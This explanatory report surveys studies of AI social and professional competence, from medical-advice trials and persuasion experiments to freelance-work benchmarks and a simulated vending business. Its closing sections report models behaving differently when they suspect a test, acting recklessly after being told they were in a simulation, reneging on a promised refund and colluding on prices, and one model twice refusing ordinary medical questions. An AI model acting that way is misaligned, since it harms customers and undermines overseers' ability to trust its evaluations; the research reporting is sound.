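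GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o ranked highest overall, but no model was best in every game. Qwen3-1.7B, a tiny model that ranked last overall, won three games. One was Sheriff, where players inspect merchants' bags for contraband and merchants offer bribes to avoid inspection. GPT-5-mini often took the bribe, which paid better than an inspection but let the smuggler gain even more, and the game ranks players by their gold. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. This may have been shrewd or just a crude habit that happened to suit the rules, much like Nemotron's refusal to give way. So a weak model's win in one game is poor evidence that it has a social skill the stronger models lack.

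The overall ranking correlated at 0.79 with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and at 0.83 and 0.89 with two theory-of-mind tests. Performance on the economic games was almost unrelated to general knowledge, but this result is unreliable because only two of the games counted towards the ranking.

Keeping secrets correlated more strongly with another social measure than with general ability. In the game Chameleon, players show their allies that they know a secret word without revealing it to an impostor. GPT-5-mini players once hinted at "rugby" with words such as "scrum" and "tackle", and then one of them explained aloud that the clues all pointed to rugby. Across two games, keeping the secret correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM, a test of tracking who knows what in a conversation, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The example with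 negotiation and comforting would lead us to look for this pattern. With ten models, though, a measured correlation of 0.8 could reflect a true one anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

He and colleagues also asked models to write themselves advice after playing. GPT-5-mini's notes on Werewolves raised its win rate as a werewolf from 37% to 67%, but advice drawn from other games brought no clear improvement on average. If one social skill underlay all these games, we might expect lessons to transfer better. But written advice is a weak form of learning, and training on the games might transfer further. The study had no human players, and most of its models were small or already old when it appeared.

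### One ability or several?

The evidence from models is strongly against complete separation. A developer who turned a weak model into a strong one by ordinary means would almost certainly get a better teammate too. The reason is less clear. Teamwork may draw on the same reasoning as coding and law, or the companies with the most computing power may also do the most training for conversation and teamwork, so that separate skills improve together. The 0.92 correlation fits both explanations. Wu and colleagues compared models mostly released within two months of each other, so their figures describe differences between current models, not how teamwork improved over the years.

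For a forecast, whether the skills keep improving together may matter more than why they do. The most useful evidence comes from the strongest models, whose results suggest that general capability no longer determines which model is the better teammate. These models score nearly perfectly on reporting misconduct, which companies train for, so similar training could plausibly improve how they notice an upset colleague or respond to a threat. If so, the remaining gap would depend partly on what developers choose to train and whether they can find enough realistic practice. It would still be unclear how far the results carry over to interactions with people, whose reactions aren't scripted.

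## What happens when real people are on the other side?

Between August and October 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine falling ill at home and decide what to do. About three quarters had a language model to consult. When given the cases directly, the models could name a likely cause nearly every time. But the participants who consulted them did no better than those who looked things up in their usual way, and did worse on one measure.

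### The Oxford trial of medical advice

For the trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues had three doctors write ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also described the patient's life and medical history, including irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know which response that was, listed the conditions that a good answer might mention, and participants needed to name only one of them.

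The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group with no model. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, and participants with a model could send it as many messages as they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

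| Model | Names a relevant condition when it reads the scenario | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Picks the best response when it reads the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. The control group did so in 47% of cases, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*. All four groups chose the best response around 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

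The gap between the models alone and the people using them is probably somewhat exaggerated. An answer needed only one matching condition to score, and participants listed just 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that wrote a longer list had more chances to match. This matters less for the comparison with the control group, who also typed short answers. Nobody in the trial was ill, and the researchers paid each participant £2.25. Someone with a real headache might read the advice more carefully, or might be too frightened to do so.

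### Where the information went missing

Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69 of every 100 conversations, compared with 95 of every 100 cases when the models were given the scenario directly. Roughly 26 conversations therefore failed before a relevant condition came up. At least another 34 failed because the participant left a relevant condition that had come up out of the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were correct, which is hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

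Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong earlier on. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the answers they got were similarly limited.

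Adam Mahdi, who runs the laboratory behind the trial, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. The transcripts suggest that the models caused a good share of the problem. Two participants with the cinema scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with bright light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the participant sent to emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would have asked the other participant how the headache started.

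Doctors spend much of their training learning to ask such questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients (cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, 2026), doctors could reach the diagnosis they finally accepted from just the referral letter and the patient's own account in 66 cases. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same skill in 12 of the longest Oxford conversations. Two experts rated the conversations with an instrument that medical schools use to assess how applicants deal with patients. The models were nearly always polite, but they rarely asked a targeted question and were worst at structuring the conversation.

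In one conversation, a participant playing a new mother reported exhaustion and getting out of breath easily. The model, after twice refusing to give medical advice, replied that these were common symptoms of angina or a heart attack. She later added that she had almost fainted and looked pale, and it listed four possible causes, with anaemia third. When she asked whether her situation was urgent, it told her to seek prompt advice if she felt worse. She had asked for help sorting the likely causes from the unlikely ones, but she had to do all the sorting herself.

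#### Neither exams nor simulated patients predicted the result

Bean and colleagues chose 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. The models' scores on a topic were almost unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenario. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

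The researchers then reran the trial with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one. If simulated patients did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real people using GPT-4o did only about ten points better, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. A developer who had tested only on simulated patients would have wrongly expected a useful product and misjudged which cases needed work.

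### Would newer models do better?

All three models in the trial are more than two years old, and current ones have more medical knowledge and make fewer mistakes. It is harder to tell whether their performance also drops less in conversation, because most later studies give the model a written case. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports one such study, which tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 cases that unfolded in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses while the facts were still coming in, and doctors use that list to decide which question to ask next.

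A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical product, was more worrying. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the product advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms raised the odds of a changed recommendation about twelvefold (with a wide margin of error, from about four to 37 times), mostly towards less urgent care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) replies that the test format causes some of the failures that researchers attribute to models. That study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how well a model performs when patients describe their own symptoms.

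The closest trial to a repeat of the Oxford one took place in China. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial register entry, describes a comparison between the Chinese model DeepSeek and an ordinary search engine. Each participant read one of 48 short cases and guessed the cause, then used the tool and answered again, so the researchers could see what the tool added. Huazhong University of Science and Technology sponsored the trial and completed it in July 2025 with 6,360 people. That is nearly five times as many as in the Oxford trial, but the model is again an older one.

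Results also depend heavily on who is asking. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with a model were right, and none of the others were. Medical students presumably know which details to type in and can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, the two steps at which the Oxford participants lost most of the benefit of the model's knowledge.

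### Clinical interviews with actors and patients

The Oxford models were general chatbots that waited for the user to lead, whereas Google built its AMIE system to conduct the interview itself. In earlier studies, AMIE questioned actors playing patients in text conversations, much as in a clinical exam, and did as well as or better than primary care doctors on several measures. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tried it with real patients at a large clinic in Boston.

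One hundred adults with an urgent care appointment each had one text conversation with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about the main complaint, then chose questions based on the suspected causes and the information still missing. It summarised the case and invited corrections before suggesting any causes. A doctor watched every conversation by video link, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. The doctor added something on three occasions, once because AMIE had mistaken a past operation for an upcoming one.

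Eight weeks later, other doctors worked out the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. It was in AMIE's list for 90% of them, among the first three suggestions for 75% and in first place for 56%. Evaluators who didn't know which list was whose found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's possible diagnoses and those of the clinic's doctors and nurse practitioners. The clinic's staff wrote more practical and cost-effective treatment plans than AMIE did.

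These results are encouraging, but the study was small and had no control group. The clinic's staff received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it may have influenced both their own lists and the final diagnosis. No diagnostic test confirmed that diagnosis in 52 cases, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases. The patients were also a select group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, but to take part, patients needed good English, a computer and a single complaint that wasn't an emergency or a mental health problem. Finding out what a patient really wants to discuss is one of the harder parts of an interview, and the researchers had to exclude two people partway through because their real concern, a pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other, wasn't the reason recorded for their visit.

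Brodeur and colleagues also scored AMIE on the list it produced, while the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues scored what people believed afterwards. A clinician saw AMIE's patients within days, so they never had to choose among its suggestions alone. The study therefore suggests that a model can get the facts from a patient, but it doesn't show whether the patient could safely go home and act on the model's answer.

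Psychiatry may be harder. *MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 models with clinicians in simulated psychiatric consultations. The best models scored higher than the clinicians on expressing empathy (2.16 against 1.22) but lower on professional interviewing (3.72 against 4.25). The Oxford conversations showed a similar pattern of good manners and weak questioning.

### Passing for human and changing minds

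Models do much better at tasks that don't require interviewing anyone. In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses in writing and decides whether the other party is a person or a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen report on a version in which each judge talked to a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 was picked 56% of the time, about as often as the people it was compared with. GPT-4o, without the persona, was picked 21% of the time.

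A score of 73% means that judges found the model more convincing than the real person it was compared with, but it doesn't show that the model had more social skill, because the real person had no need to act. The test also ends too soon to reveal most of the failures that would identify a model, such as forgetting what it heard a few days earlier.

Persuasion is harder because the model has to change the other person's mind. In late 2024, the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* found no evidence that models were much more persuasive than human experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since found some. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median chat lasted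 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
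| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to a chat about something unrelated to politics. For the coaching, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. After coaching, they came closer to matching the AI's persuasiveness, but the researchers estimated that none of the 275 people they assessed individually was as persuasive as the AI.

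Much of the AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The AI is therefore roughly as persuasive as a coached champion, with a large extra advantage because it can produce facts faster than anyone can type. That advantage depends on readers staying for long replies, and study participants have more reason to stay than a voter who can close the window.

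Some of the facts may also be wrong. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), some of the same researchers tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Participants in the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were asked to give real money to Save the Children, which partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that participants have little to lose. The AI was more than three times as effective as 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, though the canvassers had to type, which may not be how they usually work. Giving to a children's charity is also different from acting against one's own interests, so the result doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about that.

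### Agents that bargain for people

In all these trials the model spoke to the person whose mind or health was at stake. An agent that negotiates for someone has to understand its client first and then deal with somebody else. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tried this with 69 of its employees in San Francisco. A Claude model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents traded with one another for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

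The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But the short interviews left gaps. One agent bought its client a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake that a single question would have prevented.

Anthropic also ran three versions of the market on the same goods without carrying out the trades. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the much smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20 average price. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

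People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would still come up about a third of the time. A client's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent has bargained well. The builder might be pleased with $700,000 and never learn that the company would have paid $850,000.

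Project Deal doesn't show how agents compare with people, since no human bargained in any of its four markets. The agents were all Claude models bargaining with each other on behalf of colleagues, some of whom had asked to come across as nice. Even so, developers have begun to take an interest in commercial use. *How MIT Students Taught AI Agents to Trade* (2026), from MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, describes a student-built platform that can cut negotiations between farmers and food buyers from days to 22 seconds. That speed is useful for selling fruit, but it doesn't show which side gets the better price.

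### What separates the tasks

The direction in which information has to travel explains the pattern better than the length of the conversation does. The Turing test took five minutes and the persuasion chats about 14, but the Oxford participants could talk as long as they wanted and still came away with the wrong idea. A model that argues for a policy already has nearly everything it needs, and the other person only has to read and react. In the Oxford trial, the person held the decisive fact without knowing that it was decisive. The model had to get that fact from them and then leave them with an answer they could recognise as the right one.

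*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that models might be bad at the first half of this because training on text teaches them to continue what is there without teaching them to notice what is missing. AMIE's success suggests that this limit isn't fixed. It ran on an ordinary Gemini model with no extra medical training, inside a scaffold that made it keep a list of missing information. The models in the theory-of-mind tests improved similarly when researchers included reminders of what a character could see.

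People don't seem to mind the extra questions. Google researchers built another health chatbot that asks for context before it answers, and participants rated it more helpful than a standard one (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Better Health Conversations*). The study measured ratings rather than correct decisions, and Project Deal shows that the two can differ widely. A much better test would be a trial that gave half of a group of ordinary people an AMIE-like system and the other half a search engine, then scored what each person decided to do.

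Even a success there would leave much of the builder's dispute untested. A patient who forgets to mention a symptom would be glad if the doctor found it, but the company's lawyers are trying to hide the finance director's email. None of these trials brought the same two parties back together a few months later, when one might remember a promise the other had not kept.

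## How much paid professional work can AI complete from start to finish?

Much professional work produces something a client can inspect, such as a contract, a floor plan or a spreadsheet. Researchers can test a model on such work by asking people whether its version or a professional's is better. Two large benchmarks that do this gave very different results for the same model in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 6.3% of projects in the Remote Labor Index.

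### GDPval

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, draws its tasks from 44 well-paid occupations whose members work mostly on computers, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and customer service representatives. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product the professional made in response.

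For 220 of these tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the professional's product against models' products without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model in September 2025 was Claude Opus 4.1, whose work the experts judged at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time. However, a model's work was sometimes recognizable by its style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

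Scores then rose quickly. The version of *GDPval* that Patwardhan and colleagues presented as a poster at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference reports roughly 74% for the best model. This was probably GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 74.1% in a chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning and computer use*. GPT-5.4 reached 83.0%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for that model. It isn't clear whether experts graded the last two, so 74% is the safer figure to compare with the original 47.6%. OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with one another only 71% of the time.

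The newest models have no directly comparable figure. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, uses an adapted version of GDPval and reports Elo ratings instead of win rates. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra, though the stronger model, may have scored lower because it did less work.

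#### What a win rate is worth to an employer

A model that wins 85% of comparisons still needs supervision if nobody knows in advance which 15% it will lose. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time a professional saves by checking the model's version and redoing the task if that version isn't good enough. On average, the professional needs 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to check the model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and succeeds 39% of the time, so the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner working alone.

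If GPT-5.5 succeeds 84.9% of the time and the other figures stay the same, the total falls to about 175 minutes, most of which the professional spends checking. This assumes that the professional catches every bad result. When experts reviewed the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they considered about 3% of its failures catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. They most often judged the work usable but not as good as the professional's.

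### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects as tasks, covering 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation and audio production. They paid freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, for samples of past work and added some projects from elsewhere. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

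In one project, a client wants to see their engagement ring with a marquise-cut stone, which is pointed at both ends, instead of its rectangular emerald-cut stone. The agent gets a photograph of the ring and a table of its measurements, and has to produce a new 3D model and realistic images of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5 did this much better than earlier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded, and a client would not have accepted the design as finished work.

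Three human judges compare each AI result with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether the AI result fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Date | Best model | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
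| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported the July figure as 16.1%, and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists 15.80%, a difference of less than one project. The November figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. One update to Fable therefore more than doubled the number of projects it could complete.

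Over the whole period, the best rate doubled about every three months. This pace can't last long, because two more doublings would take the rate past 100%. In *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the industry analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) warns against reading 41.3% as the share of jobs that AI will eliminate, since the benchmark covers a limited selection of projects and leaves out much of what employment involves.

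#### Better models, better tools and bigger budgets

Some of the improvement came from how researchers ran the agents. In 2025 agents could spend up to $30 per project but spent $2.34 on average, and one of the scaffolds stopped them after an hour by default. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when they needed one, and more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its output costs more. The $150 limit is close to the $200 that the median client paid a person.

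The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. It opens the files, checks them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sends them back for revision until it approves them or the money runs out. The developers found this especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

These changes make it hard to say how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% is due to the models themselves. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in the same scaffold in July. Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects (15.8% against 8.3%), although it had a larger budget. Whether the improvement comes from the model or the scaffold may not matter much to an employer, who can buy good software and a critic for the agent to use. It matters more for a forecast, because a better scaffold could be a one-off gain.

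#### Why people still have to judge the work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing it with an AI agent that opened both sets of files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers set the agent's pass threshold so that it passed about 3% of the work from four older models, as human judges had. They then tested the agent on two newer models.

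| Model | Human judges | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models together | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automated judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed two to three times as much of the new models' work as people did. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and untextured. An automated judge could miss this because finding it requires opening the 3D model in the right program and looking around, and today's agents are still weak at operating such software.

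The same failure could affect social tests, many of which use a model as the judge. Calibrating a judge against human judgments works only for models like those used in the calibration. A later model may produce work that looks better without being better, and the judge's past agreement with people would then be misleading.

The human judges are more trustworthy. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every result that the judges had passed, and found no wrongly rejected work in a check of 50 random projects. This is better evidence than the 94.4% agreement rate between judges that they emphasise, because nearly everything failed in 2025, and two judges who each passed 3% of the work at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

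#### Longer projects were not harder

The Center for AI Safety found that models' success rates on the Remote Labor Index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed for a project increased. If errors compound, success rates should fall on longer projects. The evaluator METR relies on a similar pattern when it measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In the Remote Labor Index, models could finish some digital art and coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which can be quick for a skilled person.

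This doesn't refute the compounding argument, because the hours a person needs are a poor measure of how many chances an agent has to go wrong. An illustrator may spend a day on a picture that an image generator produces in one step. But the evidence does suggest that duration is the wrong thing to emphasise in explaining why the builder's dispute is hard. A ten-minute call with a frightened client might be harder for an agent than nine months of exchanging routine documents.

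### Why the same model scored 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 got both the 84.9% and the 6.3%, so progress between the two tests can't explain the difference. The typical task takes 11.5 hours in the Remote Labor Index and five in the graded part of GDPval, but longer projects weren't harder for these models.

The kind of work probably matters most. GDPval asks mainly for documents, slides and spreadsheets, which models produce well. Mazeika and colleagues excluded all content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, and most legal work because it contains private information. The remaining projects lean towards 3D models, animation, sound and design. A model can check a paragraph by rereading it, but to check an animation it has to play it and notice errors such as a misplaced arm. Many of the early failures came from agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially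 when it was visual or interactive. They delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or a house whose design changed from one view to the next. In nearly 18% of cases, they delivered corrupt or empty files.

Fable 5.2 completes about twice as many freelance projects as GPT-6 Astra, but scores only slightly higher on a test of reading charts (73.4% versus 71.0%). Better image reading alone therefore doesn't explain the recent gains.

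The two benchmarks also have different standards, and each is stricter in one way. An expert in GDPval can prefer the model's report because it is a little clearer than the professional's, even if both have faults. In the Remote Labor Index, a single fault that makes the work unusable fails it, and judges may stop looking as soon as they find one. But a model loses in GDPval whenever the professional's work is better, even if a client would have been happy with the model's.

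### How little of this work involves other people

GDPval covers concierges, sales managers and social workers, who spend much of their time dealing with people. But its tasks leave out communication between people and work that depends on extensive unwritten know-how. In the concierge task on the conference poster, a private golf club in Hawaii lets new members stay on the property while they buy or build a house. The model has to write instructions for booking these stays, using one document that lists the steps and another that contains the screenshots. The task doesn't include dealing with a member who arrives to find another family in the house, though that may be the hard part of a concierge's day.

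Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. Patwardhan and colleagues also tested requests 42% as long, which left out details such as where to find data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the missing context. An employee could ask their boss for that context, but GDPval gives the model only one attempt and no way to ask questions.

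The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that need contact with a client, such as tutoring, and jobs that need a team, such as project management. Its standard instructions to agents in 2025 included "Do not ask any questions." Freelancers supplied the briefs, and the researchers asked them for anything that was missing. A brief can therefore contain details that the freelancer learned only by talking to the client. For example, the first line of the engagement ring brief specifies a marquise cut, which the client may have chosen only after several emails.

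The critic agent replaces some of what a client does by pointing out bad work and requesting changes. But it has only the brief to work from, so it can't supply details the brief leaves out, such as that the client's fiancée hates rose gold. Neither benchmark requires agents to find a client, agree on a price, explain a delay or get paid.

The builder's lawyer has to decide whether to send a letter demanding the missing million, as well as write it. A model that does well on GDPval could probably write a good letter from a complete file. But in the real dispute, the finance director's email isn't in the file, and the company's lawyers will reply to the letter.

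Developers have started to train models to judge when to ask for clarification, a skill that neither benchmark would reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page says that the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. It also says that if nobody replies, the model makes sensible assumptions about small matters but waits before making decisions with large consequences. A freelancer who asks one good question early may save a client days of unusable work, but an agent that stopped to ask in the Remote Labor Index would be disobeying its instructions.

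### A test with a simulated customer

The tau-bench family of tests requires the agent to deal with another party. In the telecoms version of Tau2-bench, the second edition, the agent works for a phone company and a second model plays a customer whose phone has a fault. The agent has to follow the company's policy and can look things up in its systems, but it can't operate the phone, so it has to get the customer to report what is on the screen and change the right settings.

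GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% in April 2026, with the older GPT-4.1 playing the customer. The test is close to saturation at that level, but it shows that a model can ask for facts it doesn't have and guide somebody through a procedure while following an employer's rules. These are parts of social competence that neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index covers.

It is unclear how far the result applies to real customers. In the Oxford trial of medical advice, simulated patients did much better than real people. A real caller may look at the wrong menu, insist that they have already restarted the phone, or interrupt the call to answer the door. The customer and the agent in this test also share the goal of getting the phone working. The test would be more like the builder's dispute if their goals conflicted, for example if the customer had dropped the phone in water and wanted a free replacement.

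## What happens when an AI agent runs a business for months?

A shopkeeper has to find suppliers, negotiate prices, deal with complaints and remember agreements made months earlier. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has been testing how well AI agents do this. It began with a simulated vending machine, moved on to real machines, and opened a shop and a café in April 2026.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

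Andon Labs' founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, introduced the simulation in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They wanted to know whether agents could stay coherent over a very long task, so they chose a business in which every step is simple. The agents' performance still often deteriorated over time.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of the benchmark, gives an agent $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine. The agent looks for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays $2 a day for the site. The run ends early if it fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to switch the goods, even trusted ones can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages,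 and the score is the final bank balance, averaged over several runs.

Scores rose quickly during 2026. Early in the year GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. By September GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, about 31 times its starting balance. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn $206 a day for 302 days, or about $62,000, so the best agent makes about a quarter of that. This estimate doesn't show what a human shopkeeper would earn.

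The best models tend to work at a steady rate all year and get good prices by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. These models therefore seem to have overcome the deterioration that Backlund and Petersson set out to measure, at least in this simulation.

Newer models don't always run a business better than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Claude Fable 5.2, which completes far more freelance projects than its rivals on the Remote Labor Index, came 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Fable 5.2 placed orders too small for wholesale prices and bargained weakly.

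Fable 5.2 also suspected that it was being tested. It recalled from the published paper that each product has a reference price and a set level of basic demand. When a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained, it suspected a trick. It was partly right, since Andon Labs does build such problems into the simulation. But its suspicion makes the result hard to interpret, because a model that thinks its suppliers are part of a test may trade badly even if it is good at trading. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, a belief that it was being tested affected a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%.

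Agents can also make the opposite mistake. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, and that the models had then discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and acted recklessly.

### Profits from lying

Some of the simulated profit comes from dishonesty. TechRadar reports that Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". In the Arena version, where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. Later models also broke their agreements with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to two competitors and soon sold below it.

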